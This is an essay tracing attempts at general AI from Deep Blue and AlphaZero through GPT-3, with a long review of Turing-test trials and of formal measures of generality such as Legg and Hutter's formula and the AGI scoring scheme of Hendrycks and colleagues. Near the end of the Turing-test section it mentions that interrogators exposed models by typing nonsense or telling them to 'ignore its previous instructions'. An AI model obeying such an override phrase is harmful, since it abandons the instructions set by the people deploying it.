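IBM built Deep Blue to play chess and never meant it to be general. Its search function looked ahead through possible moves, and its evaluation function scored the resulting positions. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Turing. IBM's engineers built special chips that let the machine examine up to about 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function used some 8,000 features of a position, which the engineers had designed with advice from grandmasters. To make the machine play a different board game well, the engineers would have needed new chips and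 new features.

This approach worked poorly for Go because the game has many more possible moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. As Plaat recounts, programs improved sharply after 2006, when researchers stopped trying to examine every move and began sampling lines of play at random, but they only reached the level of strong amateurs. In 2013 researchers trained a neural network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a similar kind of network with sampled search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Experts had thought this was at least ten years away.

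AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, learned without them, by playing against itself. Its network begins with random settings, so its first moves make no sense. For each position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search and with the actual results, which makes the next search better.

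AlphaZero used the same procedure to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind's researchers gave it the rules of each game and a way to encode the board and the moves. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. During play, it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish did.

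AlphaZero is a general learning method for games of this type, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. It also learned very inefficiently. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Compared with Deep Blue, AlphaZero greatly reduced what people had to supply for each game, without making any one system broader.

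### Gato

DeepMind tried to combine many tasks in one network with Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). The network had about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Using the same parameter values for every task, it could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues counted 604 control tasks.

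Gato's developers converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint positions into one kind of data: sequences of tokens, the units that a language model processes. They then trained the network to predict which action came next in recordings of skilled performance. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

Most of the recordings came from other programs that had each already learned their own task, so each new task needed a specialist to copy. Gato showed that one network could hold hundreds of skills at once, but the more interesting question was whether having the old skills made new ones easier to learn.

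Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of training and then giving the network some examples of each. Earlier training helped on some of them, such as balancing a simulated pole, but not on the Atari game Boxing. These results are weak evidence of transfer. A larger version might have done better, since Gato was small even by the standards of 2022, but it could do many tasks mostly because the recordings it was trained on covered many tasks.

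### One objective for many tasks

Large language models became broad in a different way. Their basic training has the single objective of predicting the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability, *p*, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, −log₂ *p*, for the tokens that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gave one in a thousand.

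A network trained to predict text acquires many abilities that nobody listed in advance, because training favors any internal change that improves prediction. For example, a web page may contain a French sentence followed by its English version, and a network that can translate will predict the English better. Similarly, the ability to do arithmetic helps it predict the answer to a worked sum, and the ability to follow a legal argument helps it predict how the argument ends.

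In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues described OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. To give it a task, they wrote an instruction in ordinary words, usually followed by some solved examples and one unsolved case. GPT-3 answered by continuing the text, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, because whatever the model learns from the examples lasts only while they are in its input.

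To give GPS a new task, people had to supply a table of differences, and for Gato they had to supply recordings of an expert. With GPT-3, someone unable to program could set a new task in two sentences of English. This is probably the largest single reduction in what people had to supply by hand in the history of such systems.

GPT-3's results were uneven. With examples in the prompt, it correctly answered every two-digit addition it was given, 80 per cent of three-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. Turing's imaginary witness also made a mistake when adding two five-digit numbers, as GPT-3 usually did. GPT-3 answered general-knowledge questions well, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

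Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or only used them to identify which familiar task to perform. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found support for the second explanation. They gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a glowing film review marked "negative", and on many tasks the models did almost as well as with correct labels. Evidently, the examples helped mainly by showing the format and the subject.

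In 2023, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels, and the largest models they tested often followed the reversed rule even though it contradicted their training. Small models mostly ignored it. So in-context learning seems to be a mixture of recognition and real learning, with more real learning in larger models. That makes it relevant to skill-acquisition efficiency, but a good result on a familiar kind of task could come from either recognition or learning.

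### What later models added

GPT-3 handled only text. By 2025 the leading models also accepted images and often sound, which they converted into a form that the same network could process, much as Gato had done. A user could photograph a broken bicycle and ask how to fix it, and the model did not need a separate vision program for bicycles.

Developers also began to train models to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an unusually clear account of this in January 2025. To train a version called R1-Zero, it gave a language model problems with checkable answers, let it write out working of any length, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. During this training, which included no worked solutions, the model's average score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its working also became longer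 and began to include checks and new attempts at the problem.

Reward training works most directly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Some of the improvement carries over to other subjects, but nobody has a comparable automatic check for a good essay or a wise decision.

The third addition was tools. A model gets these from a harness, the software around it that also gives it memory and a way to act. With a harness, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again, or look up a fact it lacks. By 2026, such systems could work through long sequences of steps on a computer.

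These additions brought back some preparation by hand. Developers write or commission large collections of practice problems, simulated offices and coding exercises, chosen with customers in mind. A model that is good at spreadsheets may have practised on thousands of them. The developer may therefore have done a great deal of preparation for a task even when the user supplies almost nothing, and often only the developer knows how much.

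The clearest gap is in lasting learning. In a typical product, the model's parameters stay fixed after training. An assistant that works with someone for a month doesn't get better at the job the way a new employee would, because each conversation starts from the same network. The software around the model can save notes and add them to the model's input later. This works well for facts, such as a client's name, but less well for skills, which can be hard to learn from notes, as with riding a bicycle.

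Soar had its limits, but it kept each rule it learned. Developers can train a language model further on new material, but changing its parameters for one purpose can make it worse at another. Researchers have known this problem as catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. Several partial remedies exist, including mixing old examples with the new ones, but they take a lot of computation to apply for every user.

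### Sutton's bitter lesson

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which use more and more computation have always worked best in the end. He considers it the main lesson of this history. In his account, researchers prefer to build in what they know about a subject, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and somebody using search or learning on a large scale overtakes them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

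Cyc and AlphaZero fit this well. Cyc contained more hand-written knowledge than any other system, but neural networks with no hand-written knowledge overtook it in breadth. AlphaZero trained without human games and played better than AlphaGo, which had trained on them.

Deep Blue only partly fits Sutton's argument. It won through massive search, as he says, but it was still a narrow program, with thousands of hand-designed features and chips that were useless for anything else.

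GPS is a harder case for Sutton because it had a general method but lost to specialised programs for decades. A modern computer would only make GPS search faster through whatever description a person had given it, which weakens Sutton's possible reply that it had too little computing power. Unlike a learning program, GPS could not turn extra computing power into new knowledge.

Not every kind of learning works well. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM tried to make a computer learn by randomly changing its own program and keeping the changes that seemed to help. This was about as general as a method can be. Minsky reported in 1961 that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance to solve some extremely simple problems. Sutton's essay is mostly about methods that succeeded, but a researcher choosing among general methods today does not know which will succeed.

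Within days of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection, pointing out that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity. For example, the networks that transformed computer vision can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because of a structure that people designed. The transformer is also a human design. But researchers now put their ideas into how a system learns and much less into what it should know.

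Language models are the most important case, and Sutton himself doubts that they are an example of the approach he favors. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, which holds far more human knowledge than Cyc. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. Training with rewards is a step in that direction, though it usually starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. His essay is a good guide to why hand-written knowledge lost to general methods, but it gives much less reason to believe that any particular general method will reach general intelligence.

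### Are language models Turing's child machine?

Language models resemble the child machine that Turing proposed in 1950 in some important ways. They begin almost blank, since their parameters start as random numbers and the program that trains them is short compared with what they learn. Their makers try one design after another and keep the better ones. The makers are also largely ignorant of what goes on inside the models, as Turing expected the child machine's teacher to be.

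Gonçalves emphasises that Turing wanted human-like mistakes to come from learning, without special coaching. GPT-3's mistakes in long sums are a fair example. Nobody programmed it to make them, and the computer it ran on could add the same numbers perfectly.

Stored at 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits. That is 2,800 times what Turing thought a machine would need for the imitation game, but within the range of estimates he cited for the brain's storage capacity.

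Gonçalves goes further and credits Turing with anticipating that models improve in a characteristic way once data and computing power pass certain thresholds. Turing had compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance dies away, and in a larger one it grows. He suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own, while a few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He was describing how minds respond to ideas, so it is a stretch to read the comparison as a forecast about the size of training runs. The thresholds are also in dispute. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth improvements when a test gives partial credit.

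Language models differ from Turing's proposal more in how they are taught than in the machine itself. Turing planned to start with rewards and punishments and add language later. Developers of language models reverse this order. The model first learns language by prediction, then learns to follow instructions from examples, and in most cases rewards play a large part only after that.

Turing's point that rewards and punishments carry little information helps explain why this order works. A signal that is only "right" or "wrong" carries at most 1 bit. When a language model is trained to predict the next token, each guess is compared with the correct token. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so every token in the training text can supply up to 15.6 bits.

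Language models need far more text than a child does. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of language, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of about thirteen. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which is more than two thousand times as many, and later models have trained on trillions of tokens. Turing had expected his machine to need about as much teaching as a child. Children learn more efficiently than the models partly because they also see, touch and try things out, and because evolution has prepared their brains, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the models.

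A teacher also watches the pupil and explains again whatever the pupil has not understood. Nobody does this during basic training, when the model receives text in much the same way regardless of what it has learned. Later training is closer to teaching, since people or other programs judge the model's own answers. A user who explains a task in a prompt comes closer still to giving orders in a shared language, but the model does not retain the explanation after the conversation ends.

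A language model learns from experience while its makers are training it. Within a single task, it can now find and fix many of its own errors. But when it meets the same difficulty in a new conversation, with no notes from the last one, it is liable to make the same mistake again. Given what Turing said in 1951 about machines that keep repeating their mistakes, this would probably have troubled him more than the amount of data used to train the model.

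## Experiments with Turing's imitation game

Turing proposed the imitation game for machines that had learned to converse. Most programs entered in it had learned nothing, because programmers wrote their replies by hand. People did not test language models in serious trials until the 2020s. A machine's score depends heavily on the judges and the rules of the trial.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

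ELIZA's best-known script made it talk like a psychotherapist. The program looked for key words in what a person typed and gave a stock reply, often turning the person's own words into a question. If someone mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. Gonçalves notes that Weizenbaum called this a "striking form of Turing's test", but his users were not trying to expose a machine, and some asked to be left alone with it. Communications of the ACM reports that the computer scientist Alan Kay, who knew Weizenbaum, recalled Weizenbaum's shock at how quickly such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. The tendency to see understanding in a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect.

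The American inventor Hugh Loebner held the first public contest at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Ten judges at computer terminals questioned four people and a number of programs (Bawagan, 2021). The organisers restricted the topics because the programs were not very advanced. PC Therapist, a chatbot in ELIZA's style by the programmer Joseph Weintraub, won this contest and the next two. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber reported that three judges in the first contest mistook one of the humans for a machine. One of them thought no person could know as much about Shakespeare as she did.

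The contest continued until 2019, with games lasting 5 to 25 minutes. Loebner offered a bronze medal each year for the best program, $25,000 for one that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, and $100,000 for one that passed a version requiring a robot body. Nobody won either of the larger prizes, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare the field the annual publicity.

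The most successful contestant was Mitsuku, later called Kuki, which won five times between 2013 and 2019. Its author, Steve Worswick, had written more than 350,000 rules for it by hand. He told Bawagan that he had to "dumb down" the program every year. If a judge asked for the population of Norway, an instant exact figure would reveal that the contestant was a program, so he might add a pause, typing errors and a vague guess. Worswick says that Kuki has no real understanding of the questions. Programs like this are narrow AI, built only to appear generally intelligent.

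### Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent mark

In June 2014, at an event in London for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and ignorance. After five-minute conversations, ten of the thirty judges took it for a human.

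The organisers based their claim on Turing's forecast for 2000, which a machine meets if interrogators mistake it for the human at least 30 per cent of the time. Goostman scored 33 per cent, but with eight judges instead of ten it would have scored 27 per cent and fallen short. Temtsin and colleagues also object that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark. They are right, because his own standard was that the machine should mislead interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

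### The trials by Jones and Bergen

The most thorough trials are by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran them at the University of California San Diego. In their earlier two-player version, a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77 per cent. Judges in that version had nobody to compare the machine with, and may have assumed that most partners were human.

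In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore used three players. An interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Rounds lasted at most five minutes, and a typical conversation contained eight messages. Jones and Bergen first released their results in 2025.

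They tested four systems: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a copy of ELIZA. A basic prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules of the game and some recent news. A longer prompt also gave them the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human over 1,023 games.

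| System | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen's standard for a pass was that interrogators judged the machine to be the human about half the time, as they would if they could not tell the players apart. Careless interrogators who guessed at random would produce the same figure, so the trial included ELIZA, a weak contestant, as a check. The interrogators did much better than chance against ELIZA, so most of them were paying some attention.

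Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, but they would have picked a perfect imitation of the other witnesses only half the time. They were evidently responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people, and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's expectations of a human better than actual humans did. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

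### Turing's forecast, twenty-five years late

With the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa comfortably met the 30 per cent standard from Turing's forecast. They also met it overall without the persona, though not among the students. ELIZA, a program from 1966, won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific participants, and two more wins would have taken it past 30 per cent. Because such an old program can nearly meet the standard, meeting it is a poor sign of general intelligence.

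Turing expected a machine to reach this level in about fifty years, and it took about seventy-five if the three-player trials are the first convincing success. That success could instead be dated to 2023, when more than 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not?". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players correctly identified a bot only 60 per cent of the time. But players chatted with a single partner for only two minutes, and some human players pretended to be bots.

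Either way, Turing's date was much more accurate than Simon and Newell's for chess, which took forty years instead of the ten they predicted. His estimate of the machine's size was less accurate than his date, since LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 6,500 times the storage he thought sufficient. His prediction that educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction has come only partly true. In October 2025, speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the seventy-fifth anniversary of his paper argued at length against the idea that machines think.

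### Longer games and stricter rules

Five minutes may be too short for the imitation game. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and also ran the game between a man and a woman, to get the comparison Turing had asked for. They kept 37 games of each kind, played at a university in New Zealand. Only one interrogator mistook the model, GPT-4-Turbo, for the human. Players usually needed more than five minutes, and interrogators took longer to tell the man from the woman than the person from the computer.

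Jones and Bergen answered the objection with games that always lasted fifteen minutes. They recruited another 205 people through Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the same persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. ELIZA's score fell to 17 per cent. LLaMa was the only language model tested at both lengths, and its score among Prolific participants dropped from 65 to 56 per cent. That drop could be due to chance, but it leaves open whether interrogators would have identified the model if they had been given an hour.

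These results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, so its failure in New Zealand doesn't show that more time alone would have let interrogators identify the newer model. In another small trial, by Restrepo Echavarría, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games, each about seven minutes long.

Participants' motivation may matter as much as the length of the test. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, point out that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct answer and had the same people play both roles. They consider it a bad sign that interrogators failed to spot ELIZA about a quarter of the time. In their own experiment, a language model passed a two-minute test with a single chat. It failed a five-minute test in which judges compared it with a person and both humans earned double pay if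 the judge was right. They also gave each participant one role and a quiz on the instructions. Because they changed several conditions at once, it is unclear which made the difference, but the experiment shows that the same model can pass or fail depending on the rules.

The most recent trial took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In 36 three-player games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but every player was also answering someone else's questions, and the typical judge asked only five. The sample is also small enough that the results are compatible with judges who could pick out the human about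 two times in three.

Colloquial language misled many of the Finnish judges, who took it as a sign of a human author. Judges mentioned this sign in 23 exchanges and were correct in only two of them. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer.

Judges with special knowledge can ask better questions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier trial among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Such judges make the game harder than Turing intended, since he said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

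Speech is also harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a trial of systems that converse aloud, human judges mistook the machine for a person in only 16 per cent of the conversations between a person and a machine, well short of Turing's figure for typed conversations.

Current models can pass a short typed game against ordinary judges, as two separate groups have found using different models and languages. These results don't show that they would also pass against well-paid judges who know the models' weaknesses and can ask unlimited questions. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and a practised judge could try both at once.

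### What a pass shows

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the game was a bad goal for AI. They thought a test of human conversation was biased toward one species. They also thought it was circular, because nobody could define the ability it tested except as whatever a machine needs to pass. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* in 2024 that fluent language, like good chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence. According to *RogueAI* (2026), language models now routinely pass the test in casual settings, but few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

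Several speakers at the 2025 anniversary meeting attributed the result to human gullibility. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence because it is "incredibly easy to fool people". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that language models arguably pass the test, but called them deeply flawed imitators that exploit the ELIZA effect.

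Gullibility is part of the explanation, since interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human in nearly a quarter of its games. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pool of interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona three times as often. In the three-player game, the interrogator also has to choose the machine over a real person who is answering at the same time. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI system would not be so rude.

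The criticism that the game tests imitation is stronger. Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, while 61 per cent included small talk. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned the witness's writing style most often. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. A language model can therefore lose by showing too much knowledge, rather than too little as a machine would have in 1950. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests whether a machine is humanlike and is not a direct test of intelligence.

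In the study's results table, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can do a far wider range of tasks. A measure that gives both systems about the same score is not much use for tracking progress toward general intelligence.

Passing the test requires more than stored answers. If an interrogator can choose among a thousand remarks at each turn, there are a trillion possible conversations after four turns and 10²⁴ after eight. Gonçalves recounts Shieber's calculation that a memory as large as the known universe could hold enough prepared replies for less than a minute of conversation. A machine that keeps going for fifteen minutes must therefore work out replies to remarks it has never seen, though it may do so by a shallow method that works on many inputs, such as ELIZA's.

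### Whether a persona is cheating

Gonçalves thinks most critics of the Turing test are attacking Weizenbaum's version of it. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to play the game well, while Weizenbaum asked how little a programmer needed to do to make a machine look intelligent. In Gonçalves's reading, a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Otherwise the judge would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment. He thinks language models have realised Turing's thought experiment because they acquired their abilities by learning. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he adds that imitation was a mathematical idea for Turing, not permission to deceive.

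This defence works well against Kuki and Goostman, but Turing's paper supports it less than Gonçalves suggests. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". Worswick did something very similar with the population of Norway. Turing apparently accepted some engineering for the game itself, at least when answering the objection that a machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away.

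If Gonçalves's condition is right, the persona prompt is a problem for the best results. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models in a preliminary study and kept the combinations that worked best. The models could not reliably pass when told only to convince the interrogator, without the advice people had written about how to seem human. Some of this advice may have worked by lowering expectations, as Goostman's age did. In the earlier two-player trials, the prompt told GPT-4 that it was not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math".

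Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would lose by identifying itself as an AI. They add that developers could train the same manner into a model instead of prompting for it. This second point doesn't answer Gonçalves, because training a model specifically to pass would break his condition just as clearly.

In the Finnish trial, Segersven and Henttonen told ChatGPT about the experiment and asked it to write the prompt itself. It produced a persona much like the one in the American trial: a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids sounding too well organised. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped. So at least one recent model can work out for itself how to seem human when asked.

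A persona prompt also contains far less than Worswick's rules. It specifies what kind of person to imitate, but the model has to find the words, follow the conversation and answer unanticipated questions, all of which it learned to do in training. This seems very different from hiding a man inside the machine. Under Turing's 1951 standard, it is harder to judge how much of the training was coaching for conversation, since companies train their chatbots extensively to talk with people.

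## Tests that sample many mental abilities

The imitation game is a poor measure of breadth. To measure breadth well, researchers have to test a system on many kinds of task and combine the results. The tasks they choose and the weight they give each one largely determine which systems look general.

### A sum over every environment

One way to avoid choosing the tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

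Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, a robot or a program. It receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and that never pays out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, allowing for chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
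- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra digit in its program. A 10-digit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-digit program gives a weight of about a millionth.

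Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better overall because environments that follow the simpler rule carry more weight.

Narrow AI scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. That program would play chess very badly, but it has higher universal intelligence because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

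Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, partly because the sum is infinite and partly because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it in a short program, perhaps only a few thousand digits long, that goes through all possible descriptions in order and prints the first one with a K above a million. This is a contradiction, because a K above a million means that no program shorter than a million digits can print that description. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates, and no general method can tell which of them will run for ever.

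*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a practical version of the measure, which uses randomly generated programs as environments and averages the rewards an agent earns in them. This version works for comparing simple learning programs.

The choice of programming language causes a less obvious problem. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of binary digits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 digits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitably contrived language can bring even a very simple agent close to the maximum score. Choosing a language is therefore an indirect way of choosing which tasks count most. Even in a sensible language, the simplest environments carry nearly all the weight, and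 an agent that does well in them could not necessarily run an office.

### Capability and generality

Two agents with the same average score can succeed at very different tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each get 15 of 24 questions right, with the questions divided into six groups of four. The first agent gets at least one question right in every group, while the second gets none right in two of the groups, so the first looks more general.

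Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the difficulty of the questions into account and consider the second agent more general. They define a fully general agent as one that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. The second agent did well on the easy questions and failed the hard ones, whereas the first failed every question on one subject, however easy.

To calculate this, they write ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve:

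Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread, S, is larger when its successes extend to hard tasks while it still fails easier ones. Generality is 1/S.

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, and another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. For the first agent, the integral in the second formula is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the second, the integral is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

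Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to people, animals and machines. They compared 48 people with 12 programs on a test of filling in missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they missed easy series built on other patterns. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated.

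Generality in this sense indicates breadth only if the test covers many kinds of task. A calculator that could do every sum up to a certain length, and none beyond it, would be perfectly general on a test of sums.

The measure of generality also needs a scale of difficulty, which is hard to define when the test-takers are very different. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a person but trivial for a computer. A language model that solves hard problems and fails easy ones has low generality if difficulty is based on people's results, but it might have high generality if difficulty is based on other models' results.

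### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme, Levels of AGI. They rated systems by performance and, separately, as narrow or general. They defined general systems as those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
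|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Winograd's blocks program | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker | None in 2023 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
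| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None in 2023 |

The grid separates progress in narrow systems from progress in general ones, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a language model has moved up a level. To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say what proportion counts as most. A system could also fail some tasks completely and still qualify.

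### Ten abilities, ten points each

Two years later, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made a more definite proposal in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group included people who disagree sharply about how close AGI is, such as Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

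Hendrycks and colleagues drew their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving many tests to many people and finding which scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. From the rest they derived ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each, and a total score of 100 per cent would count as AGI.

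| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at zero because it could not process images or sound. The largest gain in any one ability was 7 points, in reasoning about new problems, and three of the ten abilities did not improve.

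Both models' score of zero for storing memories is the most important result, because it concerns learning rather than knowledge. The examples in this part of the test include recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft the user showed the system yesterday, and applying a new accounting format the user explained this week. A competent assistant does such things without being reminded. The same lack of lasting learning separates language models from Turing's child machine.

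Whether the zero is fair depends on what counts as part of the system, since developers can work around the problem with saved notes and old conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness, require a lot of computation, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. People also rely on notes, but an employee who forgot everything overnight would do the job poorly even with good ones.

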